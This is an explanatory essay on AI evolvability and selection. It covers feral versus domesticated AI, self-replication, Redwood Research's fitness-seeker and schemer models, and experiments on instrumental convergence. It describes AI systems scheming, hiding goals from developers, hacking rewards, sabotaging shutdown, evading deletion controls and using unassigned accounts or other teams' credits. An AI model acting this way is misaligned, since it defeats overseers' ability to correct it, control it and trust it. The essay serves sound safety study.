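The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. They use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. The abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction between domestication and ferality.

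In Tierra, an ecosystem inside a single computer, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and nobody decided which should succeed. Boudry notes that parasites, deception and arms races evolved there, as they do in nature. Müller and colleagues think some current methods are edging toward this kind of evolution, citing the Darwin Gödel Machine. Boudry disagrees, because its designers chose the coding tests that largely determined which agents had offspring. He is right about this, since the researchers' software picked the parents and ran every copy.

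A harder case is a model whose developer has published its weights. Anyone can then copy and modify it, and the developer can't take it back. Müller and colleagues argue that this looks more like ecology than husbandry, since hobbyists, customers and competitors influence which versions spread. Some will favour versions that keep people hooked, evade filters or carry out attacks.

Boudry replies that having many selectors is not the same as having none. Thousands of farmers and dog owners produced the traditional crops and breeds without a central plan. This variety of selectors may even make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type, just as dogs have developed in many directions. When someone does breed a harmful AI, Boudry attributes the harm to that person's aims, as we would if a tobacco company made cigarettes more addictive.

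This is a good answer to the claim that many selectors amount to blind selection. But selectors who disagree about most things may still agree about some. Some users want a polite model and others want a rude one, so these preferences partly cancel out. Nearly all users want a model that understands instructions, makes few mistakes and costs little to run. Decentralised breeding should therefore push fairly consistently toward competence and low running costs. It should also favour anything that makes a system look competent to many different people, even if it isn't.

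### Can people breed something cleverer than themselves?

Breeding has greatly improved the abilities that people wanted from plants and animals, such as the speed of greyhounds and the sugar content of beet. The beet gained nothing from this in any ordinary sense, so to that extent the analogy with breeding supports the idea that selection can raise ability in things with no stake in the result.

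Müller and colleagues object that most of these traits have nothing to do with whether the breeder stays in control. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, does not make them harder to fence in. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, and people have been able to control other species largely because humans are more intelligent. The New England Skeptical Society (2026) similarly observes that humanity has never bred an animal to be more intelligent than humans. The history of domestication therefore provides no evidence about the most important case, in which what is bred becomes more intelligent than its breeders.

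Boudry's test case is chess computers, which developers have been improving for decades. They now play far better than any human but have not become harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess computers show that ability in one area doesn't bring a wish to dominate. But they can only choose chess moves, so they couldn't have resisted control however good they became. The concern is about systems that can model their own situation, including the people who might switch them off. Boudry and Friederich themselves expect developers to have strong incentives to build such systems, because the systems will be more powerful.

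A system that understood how people select AI models might also hide traits that would count against it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument may be circular, since only a system that was already selfish would have a selfish motive to hide them. For natural selection to explain that selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without its developers noticing and correcting it.

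Their reply works against the claim that selection alone produces selfishness. But a system could have another goal that its developers didn't intend, and could hide it for instrumental reasons, because it expects them to change the goal if they find out. Boudry and Friederich say explicitly that they are not addressing instrumental convergence, so their argument doesn't rule out power-seeking that arises from it.

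### Judging a system from the outside

Boudry condensed his objections into a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even breeding under full human control can go wrong, because people will inevitably judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype". In biology, an organism's phenotype is its observable traits, as opposed to the genes behind them; an AI system's phenotype is what it does in tests. The reply points out that such tests are bad at revealing the possibility of rare but catastrophic failures.

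If a system fails disastrously once in every 100,000 tasks on average, a developer who tests it on 10,000 typical tasks has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. Customers who then give it ten million tasks can expect about a hundred failures. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. Even that would not be enough if the system behaved differently in tests, or if customers used it for tasks that the tests left out.

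Boudry agrees that people will probably have to judge AI systems this way, and that it carries some risk. He notes that breeders did the same until recently, selecting dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes or embryos.

Dog breeders had some advantages over AI developers. A badly behaved dog can hurt only the people and animals near it, and its owner has time to stop breeding from it. A developer may run millions of copies of a model at once, all with the same faults. Breeding without understanding worked well when mistakes were small and visible, but it isn't clear that mistakes in AI development are either. Still, a hidden fault in a domesticated system is not evidence of selfishness, because an unreliable model could do enormous harm without any tendency to preserve itself.

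### Whose survival is at stake?

Müller and colleagues wrote that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help them gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate. Boudry replies that AI systems lack a "locus of interest". He argues that deception, as biologists understand it, benefits the deceiver's own survival or reproduction. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but its genes have interests in a limited sense, because how common they become depends on whether the trick works. Boudry argues that a language model in use has no such interest, since its deceptions don't affect how much it spreads.

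He supports this with an essay on AI and evolution by Eric Drexler, who proposed dividing AI work among many services. Drexler writes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures". He adds that a single commercial system may consist of dozens of models that start up on demand, do a short task and stop, so there is no lasting, unified entity whose survival could be at stake.

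Boudry's claim seems slightly too strong. A company might offer two chatbots, one that admits when it doesn't know something and one that bluffs. If customers can't spot the bluffs and prefer the confident answers, the company will run more copies of the bluffing model and may train its successor on some of those answers. How much the model spreads then depends partly on how well it misleads people. This feedback loop is slower than the moth's, and people can break it once they notice the problem.

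Drexler's point is more robust because the parts of an AI product don't depend on one another the way genes do. Selection on parts would not be enough by itself. Genes are only parts of organisms, and Dawkins argued that an organism is too short-lived to be what natural selection preserves. Organisms still defend themselves, mainly because most of the genes in a body depend on that same body to reach the next generation. An AI company, however, can keep its training method while discarding the weights, or give an old tool to a new model. As long as developers replace the parts separately, selection has little tendency to produce a whole that protects itself.

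That could change if people ran long-lived agents and copied their weights, memories and tools together. A reader who replied to Boudry's essay expects agents that keep coherent identities and goals over long periods to arrive soon. Such agents would have something closer to a locus of interest, especially if people kept copying the ones that did best at staying in use.

### When software copies itself

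Both sides agree that feral AI would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich accept that if AI systems competed for survival over many generations, without human control of their reproduction, we should expect them to seek dominance and resist shutdown. Boudry also thinks some systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose.

Müller and colleagues argue that attempts to control evolving AI systems could make them harder to control. Antibiotics kill the most vulnerable bacteria first, leaving the resistant ones to multiply. Likewise, they argue, any control that isn't completely effective will select for systems that evade it.

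Suppose a feral program has a million ordinary copies and ten that are better at hiding. Each copy makes one more copy a week. Defenders then delete 90% of the ordinary copies but only 40% of the evasive ones.

| Week | Ordinary copies | Evasive copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 17 |
| 7 | 13 | 36 |
| 26 | 0 | 1,100 |
| 52 | 0 | 131,000 |

After seven weeks, the defenders have reduced the number of copies from a million to about 50. But most of those are evasive, and the number of evasive copies grows by a fifth every week. Without the defenders, evasive copies would have remained one in 100,000.

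The example also shows that control doesn't have to be perfect. If the defenders deleted more than half of the evasive copies each week, those copies would die out too. The danger is that an even better evader appears first. People have eradicated smallpox, although Boudry notes that it is the only human disease they have eradicated.

He regards computer viruses as the closest existing parallel to feral AI. A new virus may spread quickly, and some viruses even alter their own code to avoid detection. But defenders update their software long before every computer is infected, and decades of viruses have produced no true catastrophe. He expects feral AI to follow a similar pattern, with obedient AI systems helping to hunt it down. He adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

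The history of computer viruses is less reassuring than it looks, because it tells us little about software that can find new ways to spread by itself. In their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich themselves classify most computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection because they copy themselves without varying. People write the new strains, and the arms race has mostly been between human attackers and human defenders. The history does show that the ability to copy is not enough for open-ended evolution.

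It is also not obvious that feral selection would favour greater capability. A large model needs scarce, expensive chips, whose owners are likely to notice an intruder. A smaller program could run on many more machines and copy itself faster. Viruses and bacteria have flourished for billions of years without becoming intelligent. Feral AI systems would face some pressure to get better at evading people and finding resources, but also pressure to stay small. Under domestication, by contrast, customers pay for the large model because of what it can do.

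AI systems that left human control would not necessarily undergo blind selection. Boudry and Friederich suggest that sufficiently intelligent systems would plan their own evolution, deciding which features to develop and which to discard. They ask why a superintelligent system would submit to a bumbling process when it could use design instead. A single system in a secure position might not have to. But if many such systems competed for the same chips, each could plan its own successors without controlling which lineages won, and those whose plans led to more copies would still become more common.

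### How close are current systems to copying themselves?

Müller and colleagues cite two recent papers as evidence that the danger is near. They describe the first, from 2025, as showing that AI systems have replicated themselves without explicit instruction. In the second, from 2026, language models exploited security weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies of themselves. Müller and colleagues accept that neither result is a product of evolution, but think the ability to self-replicate could allow an ecosystem to form.

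The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, found that their success rate on component tasks of self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years in controlled settings. This rise in capability is not evidence that systems would attempt these tasks unasked.

Each component is also easier to complete than the whole task. If a system had to complete five independent steps to copy itself, and had a 5% chance of completing each one, it would succeed about three times in ten million attempts. With a 60% chance at each step, it would succeed about 8% of the time. The improvement in the whole task could therefore be far larger than the improvement in its parts, even though most attempts would still fail. Real systems might do better, because they can retry a failed step, or worse, because someone may be trying to stop them.

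Boudry doesn't deny that self-copying agents could emerge, and he supports banning their release. He disagrees with Müller and colleagues mainly about how near the danger is and how bad it would be. When they asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", he objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for an extremely long time, while AI systems have always been under human control. They replied that they had meant that people knew before the pandemic how new animal diseases could arise, and could have regulated the risks more strictly.

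Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay affordable measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that this principle often ignores the harm of doing without a technology. His example is Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He blames the ban on it for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. But he accepts that a risk of true catastrophe may call for special caution. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would sacrifice few of AI's ordinary benefits, which is probably why both sides can support it. Müller and colleagues go further. They think human control over AI reproduction must be centralised, absolute and complete, according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works.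 It is hard to see how such control could apply to models whose weights anyone can already download.

### What would count as going feral?

A shift from domestication to feral selection would probably be gradual, so it helps to know what to measure. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose asking whether a system "can become a lineage". They would check whether the system can create new instances of itself, whether changes to it persist in later versions, whether it can produce variations, whether something selects among them, and whether it has access to outside tools and computers. They want developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, including its prompts, memories and tools. They would also prohibit agents from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision.

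These checks would identify systems that can evolve, but a system could have all five properties and still be domesticated. Rana and Singh count test scores and market performance as selection pressures, and people control much of both. The main question is whether the number of copies still depends on human decisions.

A single escape would not settle whether AI development is more like breeding or natural selection. Suppose an AI system copies itself onto a stranger's server, and the owner deletes it the next day. This would be a serious security failure, but selection would have had almost nothing to act on. A better measure is how many further copies each unauthorised copy makes, on average, before someone removes it. If the average is 0.5, a single escape leads to about two copies in total, counting the first. At 0.9, it leads to about ten. Above 1, the population can keep growing even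 though everyone with the authority to stop it is trying to.

Even then, identical copies would spread without evolving, as most computer viruses do. For feral selection to occur, the copies would also have to differ in ways they pass on, and versions better at surviving removal would have to become more common. Investigators could look for this by comparing the code, prompts and weights of copies from successive months. If later copies were harder to detect or delete, and no person had made them so, selection would have begun without a breeder.

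## Does training for capability produce systems that seek it?

Developers choose between finished models, but each weight update during training also makes some of a model's behaviours more common and others rarer. This resembles selection between models, except that it acts on patterns of behaviour within one model. Developers who only want a more capable model might therefore unintentionally strengthen a tendency to seek capability.

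The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a related worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). He observes that some patterns, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, tend to expand their own influence. Machine learning tries huge numbers of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps the ones that score well. Christiano argues that once policies understand the world well enough, any that seek influence will score well, because scoring well is a way to gain influence.

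Christiano argues that training might produce influence-seeking policies because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intend is a narrower target. But he also notes that training modifies successful policies gradually, so a model may already be doing roughly the right thing before it could seek influence cleverly enough to score well. This doesn't fully reassure him. If the model still understands the intended goal imperfectly later on, seeking influence slightly more could raise its score as much as understanding the goal slightly better. He doesn't know how often influence-seeking would emerge, but finds it very plausible that it would by default.

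The argument from the variety of possible goals has the same weakness as counting states in Turner's proof, because training may be more likely to produce some goals than others. Christiano also claims that a good score doesn't show why a system scored well, and that claim doesn't depend on counting goals.

### How a pattern gains influence

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research proposed the behavioural selection model, which develops this claim. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI system that affects what the system does. "Run the tests before submitting" and "work out what would score highest" could both be cognitive patterns. An AI system may contain many patterns, with different ones controlling its actions in different situations.

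Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to train a coding agent. It earns reward when its code passes tests and when a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgement, gives the code a high score. The consequences of a pattern then form a chain:

pattern → actions → passed tests and reward-model score → reward → changed weights → influence through deployment → later effects

A pattern that makes the agent check unusual inputs will help its code pass more tests. This raises the reward, so the update strengthens whatever produced those actions. Irrelevant comments in the code may lower the reward model's score, in which case training weakens the pattern that produces them.

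"Influence through deployment" means that a pattern still drives the system's behaviour when people use the system for real work. The behavioural selection model uses this influence to measure how strongly a pattern is selected, much as biologists use fitness for organisms. To predict how a deployed system will behave, we ask which patterns would cause the behaviour during training that most increases their own later influence.

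Because developers also test models before release, a pattern can earn high reward and still lose its influence.

### Three families of motive

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motives that can each lead to behaviour close to what training selects for most strongly. They differ in which part of the chain the system aims at.

A fitness-seeker aims at influence through deployment, or at something that leads directly to it, such as reward. A schemer wants to be deployed because deployment would give it power to pursue a long-term goal. The third kind of system has a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing users, which together earn a high reward.

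Suppose one of the coding agent's tests rejects correct code. A fitness-seeker writes code that satisfies the faulty test because this earns reward. A schemer does the same because a low reward might lead training to change its goals. A system with a mixture of motives may have a habit of producing whatever output the test checks for. All three submit the same code and receive the same reward.

We can't learn which family we have from more training data of this kind. If we initially assign a 30% chance to a fitness-seeker, 10% to a schemer and 60% to a mixture, and all three would behave identically, those probabilities should be the same after ten million tasks as before the first.

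A model can also earn high reward while pursuing the goal its developers wanted. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) imagines a model that is rewarded for collecting gold coins. The model might learn to pursue gold coins, or gold objects in general if coins were the only gold objects in its training. Neither goal is the reward itself. Developers could tell which of the two it had learned by making gold cupcakes easier to reach than gold coins.

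Researchers can separate a real model's motives by changing something that is relevant to only some of those motives. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents described a program that grades the model's code and rewards compact loops, and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents described the reverse. If the first copy writes compact loops 70% of the time and the second does so 30% of the time, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour.

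They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow between early and late versions, while preferences between the other authorities changed less. This is good evidence that the run made the model more responsive to what it believed its grader wanted. But the method doesn't distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer, because both would follow the grader.

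An "honest test" might in some cases show whether a system cares only about its current reward. Developers truthfully offer the system control over its own reward in an isolated environment. A system that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if the developers then decide not to deploy it. A schemer should refuse, and so should a fitness-seeker that cares about being deployed. The test fails if the system doesn't believe the offer. Redwood Research also warns that training against systems that reveal themselves may produce systems that are harder to detect.

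### Ability that pays off within an episode

An episode is the period over which training directly pushes a model to do well. It can be a single task, but Redwood Research points out that it can also span several conversations if they share a reward. In basic forms of reinforcement learning, the credit an action receives at time t is its return:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The sum stops when the episode ends. Developers of language models often give one reward at the end, and training can then credit every action in the episode for it.

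Mallen and Shlegeris built their model to predict motives in general, and we can apply it to capability. Suppose the coding agent faces the delivery scheduler's choice, with steps in place of days and one repair per step. If it spends the first of ten steps building a search tool, each later repair passes its tests with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6. It can then expect 8.1 successful repairs, compared with 6.0 if it skips the tool and makes repairs in all ten steps.

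If an agent passes more tests when it builds a tool first, it earns a higher reward, and the training update makes it more likely to build a tool next time. Suppose, for simplicity, that each round of training multiplies the odds of building the tool by the ratio of the average reward with the tool to the average reward without it. If that ratio is 1.35, an agent that starts out building the tool in 1% of episodes will build it in more than half of them after 16 rounds. The same reasoning applies to gathering information, such as by spending a step reading the documentation.

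Training will instead weaken the pattern if the reward model deducts more than the value of 2.1 passed tests for a script that nobody asked for. It will also weaken the pattern if the episode is too short. In a two-step episode, building the tool reduces the expected number of passed tests from 1.2 to 0.9.

A model trained on both long and short tasks, say half with ten steps and half with two, should learn to build tools only when there is time to use them, but this may take a while.

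| Habit | Average number of passed tests |
|---|---|
| Never builds a tool | 3.60 |
| Always builds a tool first | 4.50 |
| Builds a tool only when there are ten steps | 4.65 |

Always building a tool beats never building one by 25%, but building one only when it helps beats always building one by just about 3%. The selective habit takes about 21 rounds to double its odds against the indiscriminate one. Training can therefore leave a model tending to build tools even when they don't help.

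In longer episodes, agents can benefit from improvements that take more steps to make. Suppose a tool is worth building only if the episode has more than three times as many steps as the tool takes to build. An agent with ten steps could then use up to three to build a tool, and an agent with a thousand could use up to 333. As developers train agents on longer work, they may therefore reward preparation that increasingly resembles a project of its own. Some tasks, such as raising another model's test score, reward capability directly.

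None of this makes capability a final goal, but if good tools nearly always preceded reward in training, a model might come to value having them for their own sake, as the model in Carlsmith's example might come to value all gold objects. Developers may often be able to correct this. As *Scheming AIs* notes, they can detect and penalise a goal such as curiosity by creating situations where satisfying it lowers the reward. The same method should work for a fondness for tools, if developers think to test for it.

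Higher reward also doesn't always mean greater ability. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* used four controlled environments to show that language models can learn to exploit loopholes in how developers evaluate them. A model that passes the tests with a trick gets as much reward as one that passes through skill, unless the reward model detects the trick.

### Ability that pays off only later

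Now suppose the coding agent repairs code for nine steps and spends the tenth building a tool for future episodes. On average, it passes 5.4 tests in the current episode, instead of the 6.0 it would pass by repairing code for all ten steps. If the tool is still available in the next episode, the agent passes an average of 9.0 tests there. Building the tool then raises the two-episode total from 12.0 to 14.4, but training doesn't credit the tool-building step for the later gain.

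How training affects this pattern depends on what happens to the agent's workspace between episodes. The table assumes that one tool is as good as several and that an agent with the saving habit always spends its last step on a tool. For agents that keep their workspaces, the table shows a typical later episode.

| Workspace | Passed tests with the habit | Passed tests without it | Odds of the habit multiply by |
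|---|---|---|---|
| Wiped after every episode | 5.4 | 6.0 | 0.90 |
| Kept and shared by all versions of the agent | 8.1 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| Kept separately for each version, with the versions compared over time | 8.1 | 6.0 | 1.35 |

When versions of a system share a workspace, a tool that some of them maintain helps them all equally, so the versions that do no maintenance do better. The habit of maintaining tools spreads only if its benefits return to the version that has the habit and something then favours that version.

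*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated such a link in a simple game. A learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its previous choice.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward but lowers the next one by 1. A learner that considers only the current reward should therefore defect every time, and the basic learning algorithm did produce this behaviour.

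The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. Each one still adjusted its own behaviour using only its current reward, but the copying favoured learners whose earlier cooperation was now raising their reward. This is evidence that selection between learners can favour giving up current reward for future reward even when training within each learner doesn't.

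The same conflict arises when each version of the coding agent has its own workspace. Suppose each ordinary round of training multiplies the odds of saving a tool by 0.9, and each comparison between versions multiplies them by 1.35. Saving tools then becomes more common if developers compare versions after every second round, but less common if they do so after every third. Krueger and colleagues likewise found more cooperation when copying happened more often.

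Researchers tried to stop learners from benefiting from their own investments by moving them between copies of the environment, so that each investment would benefit the next learner to arrive. This mostly restored the intended behaviour in the game, but it failed in a simulation of news recommendation. There, training a population of recommenders improved accuracy sooner but also changed users' interests more, which can make users easier to predict.

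A link can also arise without copying. In one experiment, a Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action, cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It tended to repeat its previous choice, which made its estimate of the value of cooperating higher than it would have been if the previous choice had been random.

Without any such link, training doesn't necessarily remove a tendency to seek later ability. If saving a tool takes no time, the reward stays the same and the odds of saving it don't change. If saving it lowers the reward by 0.1%, those odds take almost 700 rounds to halve. A habit that training doesn't favor may therefore survive because training selects against it only weakly or not at all.

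A schemer can also keep its long-term goal by working for reward throughout training and waiting until deployment to seek more lasting abilities. Training strengthens the behaviour that earns reward, and the hidden goal survives along with it. This is Christiano's worry applied to capability, and it requires a system that already has a long-term goal and understands training well enough to protect that goal.

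### What each motive would do with an upgrade

If the agent gets access to permanent storage or a way to improve itself after release, its motive starts to matter. In this case, the behavioural selection model gives different predictions for each family.

| Motive | Ability useful for the current task | Ability useful only later |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode | Seeks it if it raises reward | Has no reason to seek it |
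| Influence in deployment | Seeks it if it helps the system get or stay deployed | Seeks it only if it affects deployment |
| A schemer's long-term goal | Seeks it in order to appear useful | Has a strong reason if the risk of discovery is low |
| A mixture of narrower motives | Seeks it where the situation resembles training | Seeks it only if a habit happens to carry over |

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that many fitness-seekers would be easier to manage than schemers, because they have short horizons and developers can easily satisfy their goals. A system that seeks only a high score on one repair doesn't need a data centre. But a sufficiently powerful fitness-seeker might still take control to guarantee its score, so a modest goal doesn't make a system safe at every level of capability.

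### Why training might favour a general habit

A habit such as looking for a better method before starting could help with many kinds of task, while a trick for one programming library helps only with tasks that use that library. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explore when training would favour reasoning about reward over such narrow tricks. It notes that much of this analysis could also apply to other patterns that help in enough training environments, including seeking power as a means to other goals.

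In this model, reasoning about reward can win out over the alternatives if it gives better results from the start or if the AI system gets better at it faster. Training on more varied tasks strengthens it when practice on one task carries over to others, which doesn't help a trick that works in only one environment. Suppose practice in one environment has 5% of its usual effect in every other environment. With 21 environments, the total push toward reasoning about reward is twice what it would be without carryover, and with 101 environments it is six times as large.

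The simulations also suggest that a pattern that starts out rarer can still win if training is varied enough. Each time its starting probability falls by a given factor, the number of environments it needs rises by a roughly constant factor. This is a reason to expect models trained on many different tasks to develop general habits of seeking information and better tools.

But *Physics of RL* presents its results as hypotheses and warns against taking their details seriously. One reader objected that the model leaves out the effort that general reasoning takes. If an agent still has to learn each library's quirks, thinking about reward or better methods may only add work. So the argument is stronger for methods that replace a lot of narrow learning than for methods that only add to it.

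### What selection starts with

Training can only reinforce behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If a model would try a particular strategy once in ten million attempts, and training includes one million, there is about a 10% chance that the strategy appears at all. Pretraining affects which strategies appear and how often. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* argues that the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it tries early on, and that the reward leaves much of the model's thinking undetermined.

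In our simple calculation, two patterns that earn equal reward keep their starting shares during training. If a cautious way of gathering information starts at 90% and a reckless way at 10%, and both find the same answers, they stay at 90% and 10%. If the more common pattern improves with practice, its lead may grow. So we can't predict a model's motives from its rewards alone.

Training may also favour simple motives, because every task can reinforce a single goal. A fitness-seeker or a schemer can use one goal in every situation, while a system with a mixture of motives needs different ones for different tasks. But a schemer also has to remember that it wants to be selected only as a means to some later goal. Redwood Research suggests that this extra reasoning might fade if training never uses it, leaving a system that simply wants to be selected. This seems plausible, but nobody knows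 how much modern training favours simplicity in this sense.

Developers can also try to shape a model's character directly, for example by training it to ask before acquiring new permissions or to tell the user when it has exploited a faulty test. A less direct method is "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting a test is acceptable, so that it can earn the reward without learning to ignore instructions. They leave that permission out when they deploy the model. If the method works, a model that wants to follow instructions can do nearly as well in training as one that wants only reward. Strong selection for reward is then weaker evidence that the resulting model has bad motives.

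Mallen later wrote that he wished he had put more emphasis on how a system's own reflection affects its motives, which the behavioural selection model leaves out. He thinks reflection might even be the main cause of those motives. He also expects these motives to change during deployment as AI systems develop something like a culture, especially if the systems gain better memory and ways of communicating with one another. These are major qualifications, because in the model, behaviour in deployment is mainly the result of earlier selection.

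Redwood Research describes one way an AI system could acquire a long-term goal after training. An instance working on an ambitious task adopts the goal and passes it to other instances through shared notes or memory. If only one instance in 100,000 adopted such a goal, a developer running a million instances would expect about ten cases, though most might have no lasting effect. Selection during training couldn't rule out this kind of change, because the goal might not have existed then.

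### What the model predicts

The behavioural selection model predicts fairly clearly that agents will improve their ability within an episode, by gathering information and building tools, more often when their tasks are long, the improvements take little effort, and the reward reflects the results. The tendency should weaken if developers shorten the tasks or deduct enough reward for unrequested tools.

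The prediction about ability that lasts beyond the episode depends on how developers organise training. Developers could test it by training copies of the same agent under the three workspace arrangements and counting how often each leaves tools for later. Saving tools even when this hurts performance on the current task should become more common only where the version that saved them benefits later and developers compare versions often enough. If it spread just as much in wiped workspaces, the explanation would have to be something other than this kind of selection, such as habits from pretraining or a general tendency to favour tools.

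The model is much less informative about an agent that has only worked in workspaces that get wiped, and first gets permanent storage after release. Nothing in its training depended on whether it would keep its tools. It might ignore the storage, use it because people in its training data kept their tools, or use it to pursue a goal that never affected its score.

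## What do experiments and incidents show about AI systems seeking capability unasked?

Suppose the agent with ten thousand court records to summarise moves its work to a faster machine that belongs to another team. It has sought capability unasked if nobody requested the move, nothing in the prompt suggested it, and the agent did it to finish the summaries sooner. Capability here includes skills, information and access to other systems as well as computing power.

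The agent's reason is the hardest part to establish because we have to infer it from what the agent did. One good test is to make the faster machine useless, for example by having the records arrive slowly, and check whether the agent still takes it.

Most behaviour of this kind is harmless. For example, an agent that writes a short script or reads the documentation has made itself more capable without being asked. Researchers mostly count actions that break a rule or would alarm people, so the rates they report don't measure how often AI systems seek capability in general.

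### Written answers about what a model would do

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tests whether language models trained by reinforcement learning pursue instrumental goals more often than models trained on human feedback. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. A second language model judges whether each answer contains any of these behaviours.

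Finished models differ in many ways besides their training method, so it helps to follow a single model through training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) did this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* with 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a seven-billion-parameter model. Its developers trained it first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

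| Version of the model | Answers judged instrumental, out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After training on examples | 19 | 25.0% |
| After training on pairs of answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 600 | 24 | 31.6% |
| Step 1,050 | 14 | 18.4% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a fall. The rise is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than it looks, because most of it came before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 is only six answers above the starting point for reinforcement learning, and the versions just before and after it scored 34% and 38%. The main judge and a second one also agreed least at step 200, on 55% of answers, about what we would expect from two unrelated judges.

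The later fall is more convincing. Of the 19 answers that counted as instrumental at the start, 13 no longer did at the end, while three new ones did. The two judges agreed on 88% of the final version's answers. A preliminary comparison with a larger, 32-billion-parameter model also showed a fall, from 35.5% to 22.4%. But the researchers cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens, and this kind of training often makes models reason for longer, so some later answers may have ended before they reached a plan.

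The result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model seek power. It is weaker evidence about agents that developers train on long tasks, where more computers or time are more likely to raise the reward.

InstrumentalEval's prompts also often suggest the behaviour they are meant to test for. Alparslan and colleagues labelled its 76 scenarios and found that 41 used overtly harmful framing and 44 presented people as an obstacle. These and related features of the wording explained only about 15% of the variation in scores, but a model that continues such a scenario in the expected direction provides only weak evidence that it would act that way unprompted.

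Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how much a short addition to the prompt can change the results. In one version, the model was told to prioritize completing its objective without interruption and to keep control of the resources it needed. In the other, it was told to be transparent and accept being overridden, and told not to deceive anyone, resist shutdown or copy itself.

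| Qwen3 model | Instrumental answers with the encouraging text | With the discouraging text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, pretrained only | 66% | 24% |
| 4 billion, trained to follow instructions | 72% | 4% |
| 4 billion, trained to reason at length | 82% | 10% |
| 30 billion, pretrained only | 60% | 25% |
| 30 billion, trained to follow instructions | 82% | 3% |
| 30 billion, trained to reason at length | 73% | 4% |

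The models trained to follow instructions changed their answers the most, which suggests that those answers reflect what the prompt asks for more than any settled goal. But both versions of the prompt pushed the model one way or the other, so the experiment doesn't show what it would have written under a neutral prompt. Hoscilowicz also points out that if a developer can suppress these tendencies with a sentence or two, someone else can bring them out just as easily.

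In all this work, the models only describe what they would do, which is weak evidence of how they would act during a task.

### Agents with a forbidden shortcut

Tests of agents' actions can also mislead. In 2025, researchers found that models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working on simple maths problems, but a follow-up analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid that problem. They gave agents seven ordinary office tasks on a simulated computer with files, logs, policies and tools. Each task had an official route and a shortcut, and the prompt never mentioned the shortcut. In one task, the agent had to submit a training job before a deadline and could use an account it hadn't been assigned, which had a higher quota of graphics processors. In another, a team was about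 to run out of cloud credits, and the agent could take some from a different team without the finance department's approval.

Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The counts for each condition can be calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
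|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| The same, with critical and existential stakes | 3 |
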